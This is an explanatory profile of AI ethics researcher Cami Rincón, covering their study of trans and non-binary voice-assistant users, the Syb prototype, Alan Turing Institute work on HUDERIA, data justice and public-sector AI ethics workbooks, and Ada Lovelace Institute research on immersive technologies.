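# Cami Rincón: career and research in AI ethics

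## Who is Cami Rincón, and what is known about their career?

Cami Rincón is a researcher in AI ethics. They earned a master's degree at Goldsmiths, University of London, worked at the Alan Turing Institute and then became a Senior Researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute. Both institutes are British research bodies that advise policymakers on data and AI. Rincón's main publications, nearly all co-authored, are an interview study of transgender and non-binary people who use voice assistants, guidance on AI ethics for the UK public sector, and research on virtual and augmented reality.

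Rincón's work bears on AI governance, meaning the laws, standards and working practices through which governments and organisations control how AI is made and used. Much of this work happens outside legislatures, such as turning a principle like fairness into steps that a civil servant can follow, or explaining an unfamiliar technology to the regulator who will oversee it. Rincón has done both. Their staff profile at the Ada Lovelace Institute says they focus on the effectiveness of practices for responsible AI, ethics and accountability, and on "demystifying emerging technologies".

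Rincón is not a prominent public figure, and most of what is known about their career comes from author credits and short, mostly undated biographical notes by employers and publishers. Several publications print the surname without its accent, as "Rincon", which can affect searches for their work.

### Goldsmiths and the first publications

The earliest documented step in Rincón's education and career is an MSc in Management of Innovation at Goldsmiths. An undated contributor note from Frieze, the contemporary art magazine, describes Rincón as a graduate of the program who was researching the risks and opportunities of emerging technologies for LGBTQ+ people. The note doesn't give the year of graduation.

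The first firm date is 2021, when Rincón published *Speaking from Experience*, the voice assistant study, with Os Keyes and Corinne Cath. Rincón's affiliation on the paper was Goldsmiths, but this is not evidence of an academic job, because students and recent graduates also list their institutions. The study may well have grown out of Rincón's degree, since its subject closely matches the research interest in the Frieze note, though neither document confirms this.

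The paper appeared through the ACM Conference on Computer Supported Cooperative Work, which covers research on how people work and communicate through computers. Rincón trained in management, and their later jobs follow fairly naturally from that, since both concern how organisations adopt and control a new technology.

In the same period, Rincón and the researcher Andrew Mallinson led Syb, a prototype voice interface for trans and non-binary people. According to the design group Feminist Internet, Syb began in a one-week course at the University of the Arts London and won support in 2021 from the New New Fellowship, a European programme launched by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, and the organisation Superrr Lab. Rincón took part in the course, but this does not show that they held a post at the university.

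### The Alan Turing Institute

Rincón's next documented position was Research Application Officer at the Alan Turing Institute. According to the Ada profile, they led work to revise and expand the UK government's guidance for public bodies on ethical and safe AI. They also contributed to academic papers, policy recommendations, teaching programmes and research on public participation.

The profile has no start or end date for the job, but publications help to date it. The Turing's workbook *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024) cites a literature review and two practical guides, all from 2022, on data justice, a field that studies how the collection and use of data reflect and change inequalities of power. Rincón is one of eight co-authors on each, so they were involved in the Turing's research by 2022. They had left by March 2025, when their first dated publication for Ada appeared.

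The Alan Turing Institute's *Turing Research Ethics (TREx) Policy* (2025) describes the institute as the UK's national research institute for data science and AI and as a regulated charity. Much of its money comes from the government, chiefly through the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public body that funds science. The institute cannot make rules, so its influence depends on officials choosing to use its expertise. They do this most directly when the government issues or endorses guidance written by the institute's researchers. Its staff also deal with Parliament. *The Alan Turing Institute*, an entry in the UK Parliament's committee records, lists nine positions at the institute, from the chief executive to research and ethics fellows. The list shows contact between the two institutions, but not how much difference the institute's advice made.

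David Leslie holds one of the nine positions, Director of Ethics and Responsible Innovation Research. He is the first-named author of the three data justice publications and wrote the original public-sector guide that Rincón's team later updated. Leslie is also Professor of Ethics, Technology and Society at Queen Mary University of London and previously taught at Princeton, Yale and Harvard. His research covers digital ethics, explainability (whether people can understand why an AI system produced a given result) and algorithmic accountability (who answers for that result). The AI Standards Hub, a British centre for work on technical standards, still listed him in the Turing post in August 2026. It also lists him as a member of the expert group that guides how UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, implements its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI.

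"Responsible innovation", the phrase in Leslie's title, is the practice of examining a technology's effects on people, and adjusting it, during design and throughout its use. It differs from an ordinary audit in its timing. Suppose a local council wants software to rank housing applications. An auditor a year after launch may find that the ranking disadvantages disabled applicants, but by then the council has signed the contract, trained its staff and turned people away. A team that checks for this during design can choose different data, keep the final decision with a housing officer, or abandon the idea. The team then has to keep checking while the software is in use, because a system that worked well one year can fail with the next year's applicants.

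The people who examine the technology are often the people who want to build it, and they may not know enough about the lives of those it affects. One remedy is public participation, which means involving the people a technology affects in decisions about its design, use or regulation. In the housing example, applicants would help decide what counts as urgent need before anyone wrote the software. The council would have to do more than survey satisfaction with the finished system. Participation can also fail, because a council that has already made up its mind can hold a workshop without changing its plans.

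### The Ada Lovelace Institute

Rincón next joined the Ada Lovelace Institute (Ada), where public participation is central. The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that supports research on social policy, set up Ada and funds it. In *Making Data and AI Work for People and Society*, a podcast interview with Reema Patel, Walter introduces Ada as an independent research institute that dates from 2018. Its mission is to ensure that data and AI work for people and society. Patel, one of the founding team, was then Ada's head of public engagement. She led its research on public attitudes and public deliberation, in which members of the public learn about an issue and discuss it before reaching a view.

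Ada has no official powers either. It publishes research and recommendations for policymakers and regulators, and it brings evidence about public opinion into debates that companies and officials would otherwise have largely to themselves. In its *2025-28 Strategy* (2025), the Ada Lovelace Institute complains of hearing a great deal about the futures that large technology companies want and little about what "diverse publics" hope for or fear. It points to fragile institutions, dependence on those same companies, a lack of accountability for harms, and regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. It also says that technology changes faster than democratic institutions can respond.

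The two institutes worked with the University of Exeter on the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022), a report on how ethics committees should review research in AI and data science. The Turing is a publicly funded national institute, and Rincón helped write guidance there in the government's name. Ada is more independent of government and freer to criticise it. Rincón has not published an explanation for the move.

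The date of Rincón's move to Ada is also uncertain. The first dated evidence is *What are immersive technologies?* (Rincon and Perez, 2025), an explainer published on 5 March 2025 that sets out the basic terms and components of virtual reality and related technologies for policymakers. Rincón and their co-author at Ada, Jorge Perez, drew on a literature review and 26 interviews with researchers, developers, investors and practitioners. Work on that scale takes months, so Rincón had probably joined Ada by 2024.

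Rincón's job title comes from their staff profile, which listed them as a Senior Researcher on 16 April 2025. The latest dated evidence of their work at Ada is from September 2025, when Rincon and Perez (2025) followed up the explainer with a longer study, *Key trends in the development and adoption of immersive technologies*. That study belongs to Ada's Emerging Technology & Industry Practice research area. Ada later sought a new head for the area through the recruitment firm Green Park. Green Park's advertisement, *Associate Director, Emerging Technology & Industry Practice*, describes a team of researchers under an associate director for the 2026–28 strategy period but does not name the team's members. No newer staff page, author profile or announcement about Rincón has been found, so Senior Researcher at Ada is their last documented role, and whether they still held it in late 2026 is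 unconfirmed.

### Rincón's own public statements

Very little of the published record is in Rincón's own voice. The closest to a personal piece is an article for Frieze, co-written with Mimi Chu. The summary under its headline is about queer joy persisting through "sub-par speakers in bedrooms and living rooms", a subject not closely related to AI policy.

A search found no talks by Rincón or interviews with them. It also found no statement by them on advanced AI or on AI safety in the now common sense of preventing severe harm from highly capable systems, including systems that escape human control. The title of the public-sector guidance includes the word "safety", but with a narrower meaning. In Leslie's original guide, a safe system is one that is accurate, reliable, secure and robust. Rincón's work on that guidance therefore doesn't show what they think about the larger risks, and their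 silence is not evidence of either concern or indifference.

The co-authored documents also need careful handling because they contain several people's views. In the March 2025 explainer, for instance, some interviewees accepted that immersive devices need certain data to function, such as the data that moves a user's avatar, but questioned whether companies need to collect and store it. Rincón and Perez drew their own conclusion from the interviews, that data collection is a priority concern and may expose gaps in regulation. The explainer does not separate Rincón's contribution to this conclusion from Perez's. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin likewise credited the pair jointly when it summarised their later study.

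Institutional documents reflect Rincón's own views even less directly. When Ada writes "we" in its strategy, it is stating the organisation's position, and a researcher on its staff may agree with all or only part of it. Official guidance is less direct still, because its authors write knowing that a government department must be willing to put its name to the text. Rincón's leadership of the update is good evidence of what they worked on and the skills they brought to it, but much weaker evidence of what they would have written alone.

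## What did Rincón's research find about voice assistants and trans and non-binary users?

Rincón and their co-authors interviewed 15 trans and non-binary people who used voice assistants. Most thought the assistants represented them poorly, but better voices would have met only some of their needs. They also worried about privacy, safety and the motives of the companies that sell these products.

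The findings appeared in *Speaking from Experience*, a 2021 paper Rincón wrote with Os Keyes and Corinne Cath. The paper began as Rincón's master's thesis, which Keyes confirmed in *Os Keyes on avoiding universalism and silver bullets in tech design*, an episode of the feminism and technology podcast The Good Robot. Keyes added that Rincón "did the bulk of the work", so their share is clearer than in most of Rincón's co-authored publications, though the conclusions belong to all three authors.

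The paper is about voice-activated AI (VAI), software that people operate by speaking, such as Alexa or Siri. Most VAIs have a feminine-sounding voice by default, and researchers had already studied how this affects users and social norms, but they had mostly left out trans people. According to Rincón, Keyes and Cath, the few exceptions started from an outsider's idea of what trans users need, which was usually better representation. The three authors instead asked the users themselves what they need.

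### The interviews

The researchers recruited participants through LGBTQ+ community centres and Facebook groups in two cities, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. They asked participants how VAIs represented them, what developers should do differently, and what tensions arise as VAIs take on a larger role. Thirteen of the 15 were negative about how VAI voices represented them, and 11 said VAIs were not designed for them.

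These numbers can't show how common such views are among trans and non-binary people. Even in a random sample, 13 out of 15 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 60% to 98% (a 95% confidence interval). This sample was not random, and people who answer a call from a community centre may have stronger views than those who don't. The study also covered only people who used VAIs, so it missed anyone who avoided them because of privacy worries. It didn't include cisgender people (those whose gender matches the sex recorded at their birth), who might have made some of the same complaints.

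Interviews are better for finding out why people object to something. A few detailed conversations can show a designer that it is unsafe to assume trans users mainly want a gender-neutral voice. Rincón calls their method "trans competent research", which means fitting the research to the needs of the group it is about. They explain it in a video for an online course, FutureLearn's *Trans competent research*, and credit the user-experience researcher Alex Ahmed as an inspiration.

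### Why one "gender-neutral" voice was not enough

Many trans people have strong feelings about voices because listeners readily hear gender in them. A voice that doesn't match a person's gender can be distressing and can reveal to strangers that the person is trans. If the standard assistants sound like women or men, an obvious remedy is an assistant that sounds like neither.

The participants objected to presenting a single voice as *the* trans or non-binary voice. They said it could not represent a community whose members sound very different from one another, and that it would strengthen the belief that each gender has its own vocal range. They did not reject ungendered voices altogether, and one of their suggestions was to let users choose from a wide spectrum of them.

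The authors' main example was Q, a synthetic voice announced in early 2019 as the first non-binary voice for technology. Copenhagen Pride, several Danish technology companies and an advertising agency developed it, hoping companies such as Apple and Amazon would adopt it. They recorded people who identified as male, female, transgender or non-binary, and used the recordings to make a voice pitched between 145 and 175 hertz, a range that listeners supposedly hear as neither male nor female.

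It is not entirely clear how many people the developers recorded. VentureBeat, reporting on the study, gives the number as six. Screenshot's *IoT has a new voice, and it’s genderless* gives a figure of more than 4,000, but for people who listened to a sample and gave feedback. The developers then adjusted the voice until listeners struggled to assign it a gender.

Rincón, Keyes and Cath objected that Q's developers seemed to treat trans people as a "monolithic population" with its own kind of voice. Many trans people are women or men, and a voice designed to sound like neither does not represent them. The authors also criticised treating non-binary voices as a "third gender option". Adding a third category still leaves every voice sorted by gender, which participants had objected to.

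In Real Life's *Spoken For*, the critic Sasha Geffen made a related case against Q. Geffen argued that people infer gender not only from pitch but also from features such as the speed and shape of speech. Geffen still heard a gender in Q's voice, imagining a gay male flight attendant. Geffen also objected that averaging the voices smoothed away their differences. The trans people in Q's demonstration video had distinctive voices, often the result of practice or hormones.

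Q was also meant to break the association between female voices and servitude. It might help with that even if it fails to represent trans people, and the criticisms by Rincón and their co-authors do not show otherwise. Geffen doubted that it would help much, since Q would still be a polite servant.

### Recognition, privacy and commercial motives

The authors used Q to distinguish representation from recognition. Representation, as they thought designers understood it, is mostly a matter of whether a product includes a voice that sounds like its users. Recognition (not speech recognition) means affirming other people's humanity and treating them as equals who can make their own moral choices. For example, a company that added a non-binary voice to its assistant but never asked non-binary people what the assistant should do, or what should happen to their recordings, would improve representation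 without giving those users any more say.

Participants feared that developers were working at this surface level. Several had mixed feelings even about an assistant with trans voices and gender-affirming features, because they doubted developers would keep their promises and worried about privacy.

The privacy worry is partly about safety. If a voice can reveal that someone is trans, then a device that records voices at home holds sensitive information, even if the user never mentions their gender. Companies can also apply voice analytics, software that infers facts about speakers from how they sound. VentureBeat cites a 2015 survey in which 46% of trans respondents had experienced verbal harassment, 47% sexual assault and 54% violence from a partner. The survey helps explain why being identified as trans might frighten a user, though it was not about VAIs.

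Commercial motives made the worry worse, because participants were being asked to trust very large companies that may have their own reasons to collect and keep recordings. This makes it hard to fix VAIs through representation alone, since a company that wants to serve trans users better may begin by collecting more recordings of their voices. On the podcast, Keyes made a similar argument about facial recognition, saying that if people complain only that the system is unfair, the company can respond by gathering more surveillance data from the people it has failed.

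### What the authors recommended

For existing products, the paper recommended that designers build in privacy protections that reflect the particular risks trans people face. It also called for features for trans-specific purposes, and for VAIs that are representative and affirm users' gender. Above all, it called for public participation, with trans people involved in developing the features.

Haimson and co-authors (2023) later found support for this last point in a study of people who create technology for trans users. They concluded that such technology has the most impact when members of the community help make it. About 80% of the creators in the study were themselves trans or non-binary, so they knew the subject well but also had some stake in the answer.

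At the second level, the authors questioned whether commercial products were the right place to intervene at all. They urged researchers and technologists to work outside companies on grassroots VAIs directed by and accountable to trans communities. They also wanted strategies to disrupt the use of voice analytics to breach privacy.

Keyes's wider views help explain the appeal of this approach. On the podcast, Keyes argued that a product built for a billion users will serve most of them badly, and preferred smaller, local technologies, but accepted that some standardisation is necessary. A practical objection is that a community group has to pay for servers, security and repairs without a large company's income, and a neglected VAI could expose its users' recordings too.

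### Syb, a VAI made by and for trans people

Rincón tried to build an alternative of this kind with Syb, a prototype they led with Andrew Mallinson. Syb has a personality of its own and directs users to media made by trans and queer people. Feminist Internet credits a design team of ten besides the two leads. Syb began in a University of the Arts London course called "Queering Voice AI: Trans Centered Design".

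Syb later appeared in *Feminist Designer* (MIT Press, 2023), a collection by 43 contributors edited by Alison Place. Metropolis' *A New Book Explores the Intersection of Design and Feminist Theory* describes Syb as a prototype by a mostly trans and non-binary team that "aims to generate pluralistic outcomes". In other words, the team did not want a single standard user or a single correct voice.

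The New New Fellowship paid for a second version. The programme chose 12 projects from almost 300 applications, according to reframe[Tech]'s *The New New* (2021), and gave each coaching and six months of funding. Feminist Internet then planned a launch for 2022.

There is no evidence that the launch took place. Feminist Internet's *Projects* page still calls Syb a prototype, as Metropolis did in 2023. The fellowship's organisers continued to support four of the 12 projects after the first year, but Syb was not among those named in their series of posts, which ended with The New New's *Playful concepts and serious games* (2022). None of these sources explains what happened, so blaming a lack of money would be a guess, but six months of funding is very little for a service people are supposed to rely on.

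Rincón described the thinking behind Syb in a joint interview that The New New published in September 2021. They said the study had led to three requirements for the workshops: a use that was relevant to trans people, a "horizontal" process driven by the community, and "competent representation", by which Rincón meant separating a voice's gender from the body that produced it. The team also worked with a trans designer on its personas, the imaginary users designers keep in mind. Rincón contrasted this with mainstream products that aim to be inclusive but rely on the views of cisgender people.

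Syb follows the study closely on these points, with a trans-specific purpose that trans people chose themselves. Mallinson told The New New that the first workshop settled on "trans joy" because public discussion of trans people so often focuses on trauma.

In the same interview, Rincón called privacy the most salient design requirement for the industry and said that data collection without consent should be abolished. But neither the interview nor the descriptions by Feminist Internet and Metropolis cover what Syb does with its users' recordings or whose speech recognition software it runs on. A community-designed assistant could still send every recording to a large company if it relied on that company's software. Syb is therefore good evidence that trans people can lead the design of a VAI, but not that the result would be more private than Alexa or that a community could keep it running.

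Rincón presented community projects as only part of the answer. They drew on the lawyer Dean Spade, who divides activism into abolishing what is fundamentally unethical, reforming harmful systems that can be improved, and creating alternatives. Syb belonged to the last group. Rincón did not expect large technology companies to create such alternatives, but still wanted those companies to meet the study's design requirements.

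### What later research adds

Later research on synthetic voices mostly supports the argument against a single neutral voice. De Cet, Hope and Torre argue in *Queer, Nonbinary, or Ambiguous?* (2026) that designers can rarely remove gender from a voice, because what listeners hear depends on their age, culture, gender and experience. A voice that sounds ambiguous to one listener may sound clearly masculine to another.

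They also ran a small survey, in which 18 non-binary speakers of American English labelled four synthetic voices. All four voices came from recordings of non-binary people, but the researchers did not tell the participants this. Of the 72 labels, 39 included what the researchers call gender-expansive language, most commonly "nonbinary" (nine times) and "any gender" (seven times). Two participants used only male or female labels. So even non-binary listeners often did not hear a non-binary speaker's voice as non-binary, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to find one voice that represents the whole group. However, the survey was about as small as Rincón's study, and 12 of its participants were white.

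De Cet and colleagues are more favourable to labels than Rincón and their co-authors were to a "third gender option". They recommend "queer", "nonbinary" or "any gender" for voices meant to represent these communities, and would keep "ambiguous" for voices meant only to make gender less noticeable. The two positions are compatible if "nonbinary" describes several voices on a longer menu, but they conflict if a company offers one female, one male and one non-binary voice. De Cet and colleagues themselves warn that naming something fluid can make it fixed.

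In *Voices of 'cyborg awesomeness'*, Hope and Székely (2025) surveyed non-binary people who use speech-generating devices, which turn text into speech for people who cannot rely on their own voices. Representation may matter much more to this group because they speak to others through the synthetic voice, whereas someone with an Alexa only listens to it. Hope and Székely report that the available voices mostly reproduce the speech patterns of cisgender women and men, and often can't be customised enough to feel authentic. Rincón's interviewees may have had more pressing needs than representation, but that ranking should not be applied to people who use a device to speak.

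Neither of these newer studies tests the claims about privacy. A study that Haimson discussed in The Advocate's *Can queer people trust AI* provides some evidence and, unlike the 2021 interviews, compares trans people with cisgender people. Trans participants viewed AI more negatively than cisgender participants did, and Haimson listed violations of privacy and consent among the harms that AI can do to gender minorities. The study asked about AI in general, so it doesn't show whether voice assistants worry trans people more than other AI products do.

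## What did Rincón work on at the Alan Turing Institute?

At the Turing, Rincón co-wrote a proposal to the Council of Europe on AI and human rights, took part in an international project on data justice, and led the revision of the UK government's guidance on AI ethics and safety. David Leslie is the first-named author of every document, and each has six to 13 authors. Rincón's individual contribution is on record only for the government guidance.

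The voice assistant study had shown that trans users had little trust in companies that designed products without them. Council tenants can't switch councils as easily as users can switch off an Alexa, so much of the Turing work concerns how organisations should involve people before a system goes into use, and what should happen if it then harms them.

### The proposal to the Council of Europe

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union. While it was preparing a legal framework on AI, its policy group asked the Turing to turn an outline for an impact assessment into a method that organisations could use. The Turing produced an assurance framework, a set of steps for developers to gather and present evidence that a system meets stated goals. Rincón wrote it with Leslie, Christopher Burr, Mhairi Aitken, Michael Katell and Morgan Briggs.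 They submitted it in September 2021, so Rincón had probably joined the Turing's research by then.

*Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into four stages. Suppose a city wants software that picks out benefit claims for fraud checks. The project team begins with a risk analysis, in which it describes the software, the data and the setting, lists the people and rights at stake, and answers questions about risk. A digital form then generates a report with a provisional risk level and a list of actions for the later stages.

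Next, the team plans how to involve stakeholders, the people or groups that a project affects or that can affect it. The risk level helps determine how much say claimants should have. The team also considers what its members might overlook because of their backgrounds. It finishes this stage with a plan that sets out whom to involve, why and how.

The impact assessment starts with the harms the team has already identified. Claimants can correct and add to this list, and they help judge how severe each harm would be. The stage produces a plan for reducing the harms, a way for people who are harmed to seek a remedy, and a schedule for reassessment.

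Finally, the team builds an assurance case, a structured argument backed by evidence. If one goal is fairness, the team might claim that the software does not wrongly flag disabled claimants more often than others, and attach the test results. An outsider can then dispute the results or whether they support the claim. But the developer still writes the argument and may choose goals that are easy to meet. Engagement in the earlier stages is supposed to prevent this, so the quality of the assurance case depends on how well that engagement was done.

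The Council's later methodology grew out of the proposal and is called HUDERIA, the name the Turing team had used only for the impact assessment. The Council's AI committee adopted the methodology in November 2024, according to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* (2024). The Committee of Ministers, which takes the organisation's decisions, approved it in February 2025. A year later the Committee approved an accompanying model with resources for context-based risk analysis, according to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026). The Council of Europe credits the Turing with preparing the original proposal.

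An entry in the OECD's policy database, *HUDERIA* (2026), lists scoping, analysis of risk factors, stakeholder engagement, detailed assessment and planning to reduce harm. These correspond closely to the Turing's first three stages. The entry doesn't include an assurance case, but its list isn't presented as complete.

HUDERIA is not legally binding, so no organisation has to use it. It supports a treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which had 21 signatories by mid-June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The EU ratified the treaty in May 2026, but the treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from the Council's member states. The proposal clearly influenced an international text, but the process took more than four years.

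### Data justice

The data justice project covered all collection and use of data, not only in AI systems. The International Centre of Expertise in Montréal commissioned it with the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body founded in 2020. Rincón co-wrote both the literature review and the guide for developers with Leslie, Katell, Aitken, Jatinder Singh, Briggs, Rosamund Powell, Antonella Perini and Smera Jayadeva. Burr also worked on the guide, and Thompson Chengeta, Abeba Birhane and Anjali Mazumder also worked on the review. Os Keyes, Rincón's co-author on the voice assistant study, sat on the advisory board.

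Older work on data ethics dealt mainly with privacy, security and technical fixes. Data justice also covers who gathers data about whom, and whether they should. Suppose a police force has patchy records on a poor district. A technical reviewer might recommend better data, but if the force uses the data to harass residents, better data could make the harassment worse. The developers' guide, *Data Justice in Practice* (Leslie, Katell and colleagues, 2022), makes this point about oppressive regimes, arguing that a perfectly engineered system could amplify their abuses.

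The team organised its ideas under six "pillars":

- **Power:** who controls data and technology, and how people can challenge that control.
- **Equity:** whether a use of data reduces or deepens existing injustice, including whether to collect the data at all.
- **Access:** who benefits from data, and who has the resources to use it.
- **Identity:** how the categories in a dataset reflect social and historical assumptions about people.
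- **Participation:** whether the people affected help to decide what data projects are for.
- **Knowledge:** whether a project values what people know from experience as well as formal expertise.

In their literature review, *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice*, Leslie, Katell and colleagues (2022) criticised the field of data justice for relying too heavily on Western academics. They wanted it to draw on other parts of the world and on people without academic credentials, and to consider injustices older than digital technology. They acknowledged that a project run from a Western institution could reproduce the divisions it set out to remove.

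To guard against this, the team chose 12 partner organisations from more than 40 applicants across Africa, the Americas, Asia and Oceania. The partners assessed draft guidelines and researched data justice in their own regions. They also answered questions on Decidim, an online participation platform that was also open to other individuals and communities. Respondents said existing definitions neglected colonialism and the tension between individual and collective justice, and they wanted more attention to consent. The team used these answers, the partners' work and the academic literature to choose its six pillars.

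One partner, GobLab UAI, is a public innovation lab at a Chilean university. In its *Final Report Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (2022), it objected that the draft guidelines document "is not a guide", because it invited readers to reflect without recommending practices. The lab still thought the document was useful as a reflection exercise. Leslie and his co-authors took this approach because they believed that what counts as just depends on the context. But a developer may answer every question thoughtfully and still not know whether to stop a project.

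The developers' guide asks teams to raise questions of justice before they collect any data, and again during design, development and use. It warns against describing marginalised groups only by their problems, and against international research in which poorer countries supply data that only richer ones can exploit. The institute's companion guide for policymakers, *Data Justice in Practice* (2022), offers questions for each stage of making policy on data and digital infrastructure.

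### The public-sector workbooks

The Ada Lovelace Institute credits Rincón with leading the update of Leslie's original guide, which the Turing and two government bodies published in 2019. The UK's National AI Strategy called for a revision in 2021, and the Turing team produced eight workbooks over the next two years. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice*, the introductory workbook, confirms that the series is the update.

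The introduction has 11 authors: Leslie, Rincón, Briggs, Perini, Jayadeva, Ann Borda, SJ Bennett, Burr, Aitken, Katell and Claudia Fischer. The two sustainability workbooks have the same authors plus Janis Wong and Ismael Kherroubi Garcia. Rincón is listed second on all three, higher than on the earlier projects. This fits Ada's account of Rincón's leading role, though the acknowledgements don't list who led the work.

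Leslie's guide explains how to apply ethical principles and sets out a governance framework. The workbooks add a training course in which civil servants learn the concepts and then practise them in workshops, with timed exercises, fictional characters and notes for the facilitator. The cases come from policing, transport, social care, healthcare, education and urban planning.

In the workbooks, "safety" keeps the mostly technical meaning it had in Leslie's guide. A traffic system would be unsafe in this sense if it failed in heavy rain or if an intruder could easily tamper with it. *AI Sustainability in Practice Part One* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023) also mentions, in one passage, that someone could misuse a powerful "frontier" model to create bioweapons or cyber threats. But the workbooks' exercises prepare a council to manage a particular public service, and would be of little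 help to a laboratory trying to keep control of a highly capable model.

"Sustainability" here mainly refers to whether a project remains acceptable to the people it affects as the system and its surroundings change, though it also covers environmental effects. The sustainability workbooks contain the fullest account of public participation, which they teach through one long case study.

### The urban planning case

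The case concerns a fictional borough with a housing crisis. The council wants 10,000 new homes in ten years, half of them affordable, but choosing sites can take ten months and approving each application another three. The council proposes a machine learning model that would classify every site in the borough as suitable or unsuitable for housing. Planners would review the suitable sites and consult the public, but neighbours could no longer comment on individual applications.

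The model would learn from sites the council had already accepted and an equal number it had not, labelled "unsuitable". That label is questionable because, under the old system, the council considered only sites that developers, landowners and estate agents had proposed, so some of the "unsuitable" sites may be good ones that nobody had put forward.

In the stakeholder analysis, workshop participants first work out who could gain or lose. Hayley, who lives in an overcrowded flat with her family of five, might get a home sooner, but it might be too far from her autistic son's specialist school. Ali, who is 17, could lose the community garden he helps to run. Terry, a shop worker, fears new development will push up his rent, while Tom, a property owner, hopes to sell. Participants then decide whose interests need priority, considering who has the most at stake and the least influence.

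In one exercise, participants reflect on **the team's own position**, or "positionality", meaning how people's backgrounds and circumstances affect what they notice. Two of the three council staff in the case live outside the borough, and the third, Michael, proposed the project partly because he wants a career in AI. None of them is waiting for a council home. Participants record the team's strengths as hot air in a balloon and its limitations as sandbags, then list the missing viewpoints. The exercise comes from a design tool by Josie Young and Feminist Internet, the group Rincón had worked with on Syb. Rincón may have brought it to the Turing, but the workbook contains no confirmation of this.

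**Choice of objective and method.** Participants then decide how much control to give residents over the stakeholder impact assessment, a structured review that the team repeats over the project's life:

| Objective | What residents can do |
|---|---|
| Inform | Read the published assessment |
| Consult | Comment on it, for the team to consider |
| Partner | Share the decision on whether the project is justified |
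| Empower | Carry out their own assessment and make that decision |

Greater risks and larger gaps in the team's knowledge call for more control. If participants choose only to inform or consult, the fictional council overrules them and requires a partnership. They also have to choose a practical method. A survey is cheap, but its questions may reflect the team's assumptions. A citizens' jury brings together 12 to 24 residents for two to seven days, which allows proper discussion but costs more and includes few people. Some residents will need childcare, transport or payment to take part.

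**Impact assessment.** The first assessment takes place during design. In the second workbook, *AI Sustainability in Practice Part Two*, Leslie, Rincón and colleagues (2023) ask whether AI is the right solution, whether the definition of "suitable" is reasonable, and how the system could affect people's rights. Participants weigh faster housing against the loss of contact between residents and planners, and vote on whether to build the model. The council goes ahead, but restores the consultation with neighbours and limits the first release to a small area.

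A second assessment follows once the team has trained and tested the model. By then, the team has removed information about green and public space to get more results, because the model was rejecting sites with a lot of it. The team has also added commercial buildings, so the new assessment gives more weight to local business owners. The assessment doesn't do the same for users of green spaces, although the team promises to watch for problems. The model's test scores are acceptable, but they measure only how well it reproduces the council's labels, not whether losing a site would matter to the people who use it.

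Soon after the model is deployed, a developer applies to build over Ali's garden, and Terry says the plan is pricing him out. Katherine, who is 73, gets an accessible home, but the nearby leisure centre has closed and the model's data is out of date. Participants must reassess the model and decide whether to update or withdraw it.

Neither choice solves everything. An update brings in current data and protects green space again, but complaints continue about rising prices, the effect on local businesses and the definition of "affordable". Residents welcome withdrawal because it gives them a chance to settle such questions first, but housebuilding falls back to its old pace. Hayley might reasonably prefer the update. The case is realistic because more participation doesn't remove the conflict between people who need homes and people who want to keep a garden.

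### Can consultation change who has power?

Critics often object that exercises like these make a decision look legitimate without giving anyone else control over it. A council might listen to residents about where the homes should go without letting them discuss whether to use the model. The council would then be using what the data justice guide calls "agenda-setting power", the power to limit other people's options before they choose.

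ECNL, a European legal organisation, and Data & Society, an American research institute, had similar concerns about HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method. In a letter, they warned that it could become "performative, weakened, or ineffective". They wanted its design to give more weight to civil society and affected communities.

The workbooks acknowledge that engagement can be "cosmetic" or serve as public relations. Their main answer is to make teams put in writing, in advance, how much control stakeholders will have. They class consultation as a low level of control, so a council that follows them can't honestly present a survey as shared decision-making. They also say that a team forced by time or money to offer less control should record its reasons. For people who would otherwise be at a disadvantage in discussions with officials and experts, they recommend training and resources.

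This makes token participation easier to spot, but doesn't prevent it. The project team and its managers still choose how much control to give away. Stakeholder impact assessments are also voluntary, unlike the data protection and equality assessments that the workbooks describe as obligatory. The planning case has the same weakness, since the council goes ahead with the model however the participants vote. The later exercises depend on this, but it also shows that the vote is only advisory. The strongest safeguard is the "empower" option, under which residents decide whether the project is justified, but a council under pressure to build has more reason to avoid it than any other option.

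It is hard to tell how much difference the workbooks have made in practice. According to their acknowledgements, the Ministry of Justice helped to test the sustainability exercises before publication, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission helped to test those in the introduction. But testing a training course isn't evidence that any public body was using the guidance on live projects in 2025 or 2026. The workbooks' case studies don't refer to specific AI projects, so they can't show whether the process would have changed a real council's decision.

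## What has Rincón's research at the Ada Lovelace Institute found?

Rincón and their colleagues at Ada found that immersive technologies can collect far more data about people than phones or laptops do, and that UK law may not fully protect that data. They also found that by 2025 the technologies had many specialised uses but no mass market. Sales of smart glasses have since grown quickly, so the finding about the mass market is partly out of date.

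The research is part of Ada's "Return to reality" project, which the Minderoo Foundation funded. The project's first publication was the March 2025 explainer *What are immersive technologies?* The byline names only Rincón and Perez, but the acknowledgements also list Mahi Hardalupas and Hannah Claus as authors. The team reviewed the literature between November 2023 and May 2024. It also interviewed 26 people who worked in the UK, Europe and the US. Some develop or invest in the technology, so the interviews are a better guide to how the devices work than to how the public feels about them.

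### Four types, and a dispute about "immersive"

Policymakers and regulators have had no common vocabulary for these products. Rincon and Perez distinguish four types, mainly by how far users lose awareness of their physical surroundings:

| Type | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Augmented reality (AR) | Adds digital images or sound to the user's surroundings | *Pokémon Go* on a phone |
| Mixed reality (MR) | Shows the surroundings through a headset's cameras and lets the user interact with physical and virtual things together | Apple Vision Pro |
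| Virtual reality (VR) | Places one user in a computer-generated 3D environment and largely shuts out the physical one | A therapy session in a headset |
| Immersive virtual worlds | Let many users meet as avatars, the figures that represent them | VRChat |

The interviewees mostly agreed on what AR and VR mean, but not on the other two terms. Companies add to the confusion. Microsoft markets its HoloLens headset as MR, although it fits the explainer's definition of AR better. Apple calls the Vision Pro "spatial computing", which one interviewee attributed to branding. Eight of the 26 interviewees criticised the lack of standard terms.

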